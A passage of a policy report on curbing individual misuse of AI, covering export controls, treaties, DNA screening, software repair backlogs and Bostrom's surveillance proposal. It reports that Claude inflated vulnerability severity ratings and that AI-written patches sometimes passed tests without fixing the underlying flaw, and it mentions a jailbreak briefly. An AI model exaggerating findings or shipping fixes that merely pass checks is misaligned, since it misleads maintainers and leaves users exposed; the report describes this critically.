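On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

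Under these exemptions, people abroad could still use Chinese models in both of the usual ways, by sending requests to servers such as DeepSeek's or by downloading weights that are already published. The draft could affect models that Chinese companies haven't released yet, because open-source exports would need a licence, although a simplified one. If officials refused licences for the models that are best at hacking, this would affect individuals everywhere, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, but it also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

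### A duty on every state: Resolution 1540

To reach a person abroad, a country needs the cooperation of the government where they live. International law already requires this cooperation on weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. Khan's network had exploited countries with weak controls. One supplier was a factory in Malaysia, which then had no comprehensive law on such exports.

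The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation that isn't acting under the lawful authority of any state, which describes the individuals in question here exactly. It gives every state three duties:

1. It must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or use such weapons.
3. It must control the related materials, through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export controls.

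The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all members, including those that never joined the treaties on these weapons.

The second duty already covers someone who uses a chatbot to make nerve gas, because it applies whatever tools a person uses. The third duty might also extend to some AI models. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control list, so a government that listed a model with dangerous biological knowledge would arguably have to control it. But governments don't have to list any models. The resolution does not cover hacking or conventional bombs.

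Enforcement is weak. A Council committee collects reports from governments and connects countries that need help with those that offer it, but it can't inspect laboratories or punish governments. A poor country may also pass the required law without having anyone to enforce it.

The resolution's great advantage as a template for AI rules is speed. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, often years later, whereas the Council can bind every country with one vote. A new resolution could require every state to make developers and hosts on its territory guard against their models helping with weapons of mass destruction. That would cover countries whose governments have never thought about the problem.

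However, software is much harder to control than uranium because it can be copied without limit. If 190 of the UN's 193 members enforced such a rule perfectly, a single website in one of the other three could still supply a downloadable model to the whole world. Those three countries could supply uranium only if they had some, and each sale would reduce their stock.

Political agreement would also be harder to reach than in 2004, when none of the five countries that can veto a resolution (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons. Open-weight models are commercial products and a source of influence abroad, and China would give up the most. A resolution limited to biological weapons has the best chance of passing, because no government benefits when one of its residents starts an epidemic, and developers could filter out the most dangerous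 knowledge and still publish their models.

### Cybercrime treaties and extradition

The main agreement on hacking is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe drew up and many countries outside Europe have joined. Its members must outlaw computer intrusion, keep a contact point open at all hours and be able to order a company to preserve data quickly.

Quick preservation is especially useful for hosted models. If a foreign police force needs six months to obtain records through ordinary legal channels, Anthropic's default 30-day storage period will have expired long before then, unless someone has ordered the company to save the conversations.

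The convention also requires a member that refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its citizen to put the case to its own prosecutors on request. China and Russia haven't joined, but in October 2025 both signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime, which has a similar rule and takes effect after 40 countries ratify it.

If the South Korean bank attacker does live in Guangdong, a treaty of this kind is the most realistic route to a trial. South Korea would send the evidence and China would consider a prosecution. Chinese prosecutors could still decline, and a treaty does little to help identify the attacker.

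The UN convention could help governments pursue their critics. It lets governments ask one another for electronic evidence about any serious crime, which it defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes criticising the government. Members can refuse requests they believe are political, so the danger depends largely on whether they do.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

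On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

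The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and South Korea, so the right governments would take part. But its declarations aren't binding, and the proposal is mainly about AI that acts without human direction. An agent directed by a criminal is still under human control in that narrow sense. The part on disclosure could still help with individuals if governments agreed to share reports of misuse quickly, but Burnham would have to ask for that specifically.

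### Capture, overreach and weak enforcement

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford and its competitors can't. Anthropic's thresholds weaken the simplest version of this charge because they would exempt start-ups. Compliance costs would still burden a company just above the thresholds more than Anthropic, and a power to block releases could make it very hard to publish strong open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's products.

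The secret White House framework is better evidence of capture than Amodei's proposals are. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House accepted the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry don't know its thresholds or who the trusted partners are. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on both left and right want the text published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same in mid-October. Developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen. The exact questions about hacking may need to stay secret, but the government could still publish its definition of a covered model.

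Overreach is a more serious danger, because a government that can withdraw a model can also threaten to do so to get other things it wants. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. It still thinks Congress may need to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Those limits would have improved the handling of Fable 5, because Anthropic would have learned what the government was worried about and a judge could have asked why a narrow jailbreak justified cutting off every foreigner.

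Many existing rules are also too weak to change a large company's behaviour. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that bears its full duties, one with $500 million in revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a comparable failure, a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a fine of $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California.

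Even a large fine works only on a company that wants to keep doing business in the place that imposes it. The EU's duties apply to a Chinese developer that offers an open-weight model in Europe, and the EU's exemption for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk. If the developer ignores its duties, the Commission can fine it and order it to withdraw the model. The developer might then leave the European market, but anyone in Europe who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

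## What protects people if access controls fail?

If people get hold of dangerous models despite the rules, a society can still protect itself by becoming more resilient, so that attacks succeed less often and do less damage. It could also watch everyone closely enough to catch attackers before they act, whatever tools they use.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Filters, vetting and export controls are meant to limit which AI abilities exist or who gets them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect such measures to become less effective as more developers can afford to train capable models. They want governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm once people have an ability. Countries similarly respond to climate change by both cutting emissions and preparing for the warming they fail to prevent.

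Suppose a water company is worried that someone will use AI to shut down its pumps. It can adapt at three points:

- Avoid: make the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through better detection of intruders and agreements between governments to prosecute them.
- Defend: make an attempt less likely to succeed, by using AI to look for weaknesses and sharing warnings with other utilities.
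- Remedy: limit the damage from a successful attack, with spare equipment, a plan for quick repairs and compensation for customers.

Small improvements at each point compound, because the expected damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the cost of each success. If the company faces four serious attempts a year, one in ten succeeds and each success costs $5 million, it should expect to lose $2 million a year. Halving all three numbers cuts the expected loss to $250,000. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to generate ideas and don't claim that any particular measure works.

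Resilience can also deter some attackers. A person who doesn't fear prison may still give up on an attack they think will probably fail. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), takes its title from a similar idea. Denial doesn't deter people who badly overestimate their chances, but they are also more likely to fail.

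### How long is the adaptation buffer?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for these preparations an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will have some dangerous ability, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner expects the buffer to end because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. A government can monitor the few companies that train the best models, but to keep one particular ability from everyone forever, it has to monitor more people each year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the government has to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

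Governments and companies can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the release of dangerous models or by forecasting their abilities earlier. For hacking, the latest gap between vetted access and free download was about five months, from June to November 2026. A reliable forecast in January would have given defenders ten months.

Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together. Someone might also find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

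### Do repairs keep up with discoveries?

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, preserved the 22 May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, flaws with a released repair | 97 | 629 |
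| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Still to repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for each one that maintainers repaired.

Findings from the security firm VulnCheck are bleaker. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

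*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains most of the disagreement. The count of 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Since VulnCheck's September review, the larger count has risen by 208, from 421, and the smaller one by 15. Repairs have therefore not stalled as badly as VulnCheck suggests, though they are still far behind. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, most of which nobody outside the company has checked. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

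Many of the reports aren't urgent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers rating the same flaws. Each false alarm takes up a volunteer's time, so exaggerated reports delay important repairs.

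AI might help by writing the repairs too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved, and some repairs passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are easier to repair. For now, a maintainer who accepts an AI-written repair without an expert's review may wrongly believe the program is safe.

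Large companies are coping better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many repairs as usual. The ledger doesn't include repairs that Anthropic's partners make to their own products, so it mainly tracks open-source projects, many of which volunteers run.

### From a repair to a safe computer

A patch protects users only once they install it. Users take a median of 87 days after disclosure to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and 107 days to patch other flaws, according to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data are from February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

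Suppose maintainers need 60 days to write a repair, and half the users install it within the usual 87 days after that. The other half are still exposed after 147 days, when a five-month buffer has almost run out. Releasing the repair also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw is.

*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of unrepaired serious flaws were over 90 days old. This looks much worse than the Moody's median, but old flaws will always dominate a list of unrepaired ones because it leaves out everything the firms have already fixed.

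Defenders don't have to repair every known flaw, because attackers use only a small share of them. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. If a firm has 1,000 flaws and attackers will use 14 of them (1.4%), repairing 100 at random would remove one or two of the 14. A good ranking might put 11 of them in the first 100.

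Defenders also often have more time to fix flaws than the news suggests. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited. For 46.9% of them, more than a year passed between publication and confirmed exploitation. That figure is probably too high, since CISA started its list only in 2021 and had to add many older flaws at once. For another 12.9%, confirmation came on or before the day of publication, so even a firm that installs every patch immediately would have been exposed.

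A firm can limit the damage from those attacks if it keeps backups that an intruder can't reach and can run essential equipment by hand. It can also catch the crime at a later stage. At a bank taking part in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account.

### Checking orders for DNA

In biology, the best place to intervene may be the purchase of materials. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that make whatever sequence the customer supplies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a real person with a legitimate use for the DNA. Staff investigate any order that raises concern.

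Screening can offset a model's help without changing the model. In the earlier example of an attacker who must meet four requirements, the model's help with knowledge raised the overall chance of success from 0.16% to 0.64%. If screening cuts the chance of getting materials from 20% to 5%, the overall chance falls back to 0.16%.

The United States first required screening in April 2024, but only for researchers with federal life-science funding (the health department's account is ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, use screening software tested by NIST, the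 US standards agency, and keep records for at least eight years. The software companies must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory must run only jobs the software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

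It doesn't cover people who pay with their own money, as most of the attackers who matter here would. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may choose to screen everybody, but they aren't required to. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills and cover every supplier. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter that asks for a legal requirement. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI companies benefit when another industry screens for misuse, but DNA manufacturers signed too, and they would bear much of the cost. A common rule would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

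The European Commission has proposed a biotechnology law that includes screening, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The European Parliament and member governments must approve the proposal before it becomes binding. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers to screen orders and customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

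Screening also has technical gaps. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), welcomes the American policy but thinks a determined attacker could exploit weaknesses in its wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that many older benchtop machines are already in use and that buying synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous organism. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and its funding for the work isn't guaranteed.

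Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% passed the tests, and the pass rate was the same among suppliers that screen and those that don't, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being refused, but one who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid refusal by ordering from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

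### Early warning and protective equipment

If somebody releases a contagious disease, the damage depends heavily on how soon doctors notice. If the number of infections doubles every five days, finding the outbreak 30 days earlier means finding it when 1/64 as many people are infected. Hospitals can look for unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can test sewage or patient samples for unfamiliar organisms. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and describe the failures it exposed in part of their report.

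Protective equipment helps even when nobody yet knows what the disease is. If each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, measures that block more than 60% of infections make the outbreak shrink. If each would infect six others, the measures have to block more than 83%, which is much harder to keep up. Toner, who isn't a biosecurity expert, gives stockpiling equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing medicines that work against many pathogens as examples of what could be done in advance. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, partly because they would help just as much in a natural pandemic.

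### Where attackers keep the advantage

Defence works best when software updates automatically, because one fix can reach millions of machines and attackers then have to find a new flaw. It is much weaker for small hospitals with old equipment they can't switch off to update, and for water and power systems that go years without software fixes.

In biology, attackers keep the advantage until there is a vaccine, and an epidemic's first deaths are irreversible. Preventing a biological attack is therefore more valuable than preventing a hacking campaign of the same initial size.

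Most of these measures would do nothing against a shooting or a car bomb. Street barriers and good emergency care save lives, but a person with an ordinary weapon can kill dozens before anyone responds. The harm is limited, though, because it doesn't spread from one victim to the next.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Resilience can't help if a weapon is easy to make from common materials and no defence exists. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future technology may be like this. He argues that states would then need to intercept nearly every attempt, which would take real-time surveillance of everyone everywhere.

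Bostrom gives the example of a device that everyone would have to wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could speak to the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of global output.

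Bostrom presents this only as what stability might require in such a world, and he attaches conditions:

- The expected harm must be severe enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance. He thinks even people who distrust the government would accept much more surveillance if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a region.
- The system must cover the whole world, because one country without it could shelter an attacker. That requires much stronger global governance than exists now.
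- The design should limit abuse. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed.

For some technologies, the system would also have to be in place before anyone invented the weapon, since the first warning might be the disaster itself. This is the hardest condition to meet in a democracy, because a government would be asking people to give up privacy for protection from a weapon that doesn't exist.

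### Error, abuse and tyranny

A worldwide system would have the same problem with false alarms as a provider's classifiers, even if it were far more accurate. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 false alarms a day, or about 2.9 million a year. If 120 people a year made a serious attempt, there would be roughly 24,000 false alarms for each of them.

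The system would also have to catch almost every attempt. If it had a 99% chance of catching each of 120 independent attempts in a year, it would still have a 70% chance of missing at least one. At 99.9%, the chance of a miss would be 11%.

A surveillance system that can recognise a bomb plot can also recognise a strike meeting or a journalist's source, so governments could use it against people who threaten nobody. Officials would probably begin by using it only to prevent mass murder, then find it hard to explain why they shouldn't use the same recordings to solve burglaries or find tax evaders. Some of those uses would be popular, which would make the system harder to remove.

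The most serious objection is that surveillance could make a tyranny permanent. People who want to remove a dictator have to meet and plan without being discovered. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of 16 million, and any of them might have refused an order. AI could do most of that work, so a dictator would depend on far fewer people. Bostrom accepts that a system a tyrant could take over is dangerous to build, even if its builders never intend that use. Requiring several bodies to agree reduces the danger only while those bodies remain independent, and authoritarian governments often weaken independent institutions early on.

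A tyranny may be better than the end of civilisation, as Bostrom's supporters can reply, but the comparison has to include the probability of each. If surveillance lowers the yearly chance of devastation by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by 0.2 points, it is worthwhile only if devastation is more than twice as bad as the tyranny. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and the case for surveillance depends on the first being large.

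The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people will misuse AI but argues that measures this drastic should have to meet a high bar. It points out that controlling nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although governments at least had enriched uranium to control. Software has no such bottleneck, so governments would have to watch people instead.

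### What each approach costs and covers

Bostrom's system would cost the United States about $48 billion a year, at $140 per person. Giving a reusable mask to each of 50 million essential workers would cost a one-time $1.5 billion, assuming $30 per mask.

| Measure | Cost | Speed | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and keeping backups | Spread over many organisations | Months for many users | Hacking | Old equipment and flaws attackers find first |
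| Screening DNA orders | Falls mostly on suppliers and government testers | October 2027 for federally funded American buyers | Biological weapons made with synthetic DNA | Private buyers, older machines and other routes |
| Disease monitoring and protective equipment | Billions of dollars | Years to build properly | Contagious diseases, natural or deliberate | The first victims, and diseases that spread very easily |
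| Surveillance of everybody | About $1.1 trillion a year worldwide | Probably decades, since every country has to join | In principle, any attack with visible preparations | Missed attackers, and abuse by the people in charge |

Surveillance covers the widest range of attacks in theory, but it is the slowest and most expensive measure, and the only one that could itself cause a catastrophe. Resilience can start locally. A hospital that installs software fixes is safer even if no other hospital does, whereas Bostrom's surveillance system needs nearly every government to take part.

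Bostrom also proposes narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. These would intrude on thousands of people who handle dangerous materials instead of billions who don't. They fit the biological danger reasonably well, because an attacker still has to get equipment and materials from someone. They would fail against a weapon that anyone could make from household goods, but nobody is known to have found one. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can disappear once a defence becomes affordable, but a surveillance state built to deal with it might remain.
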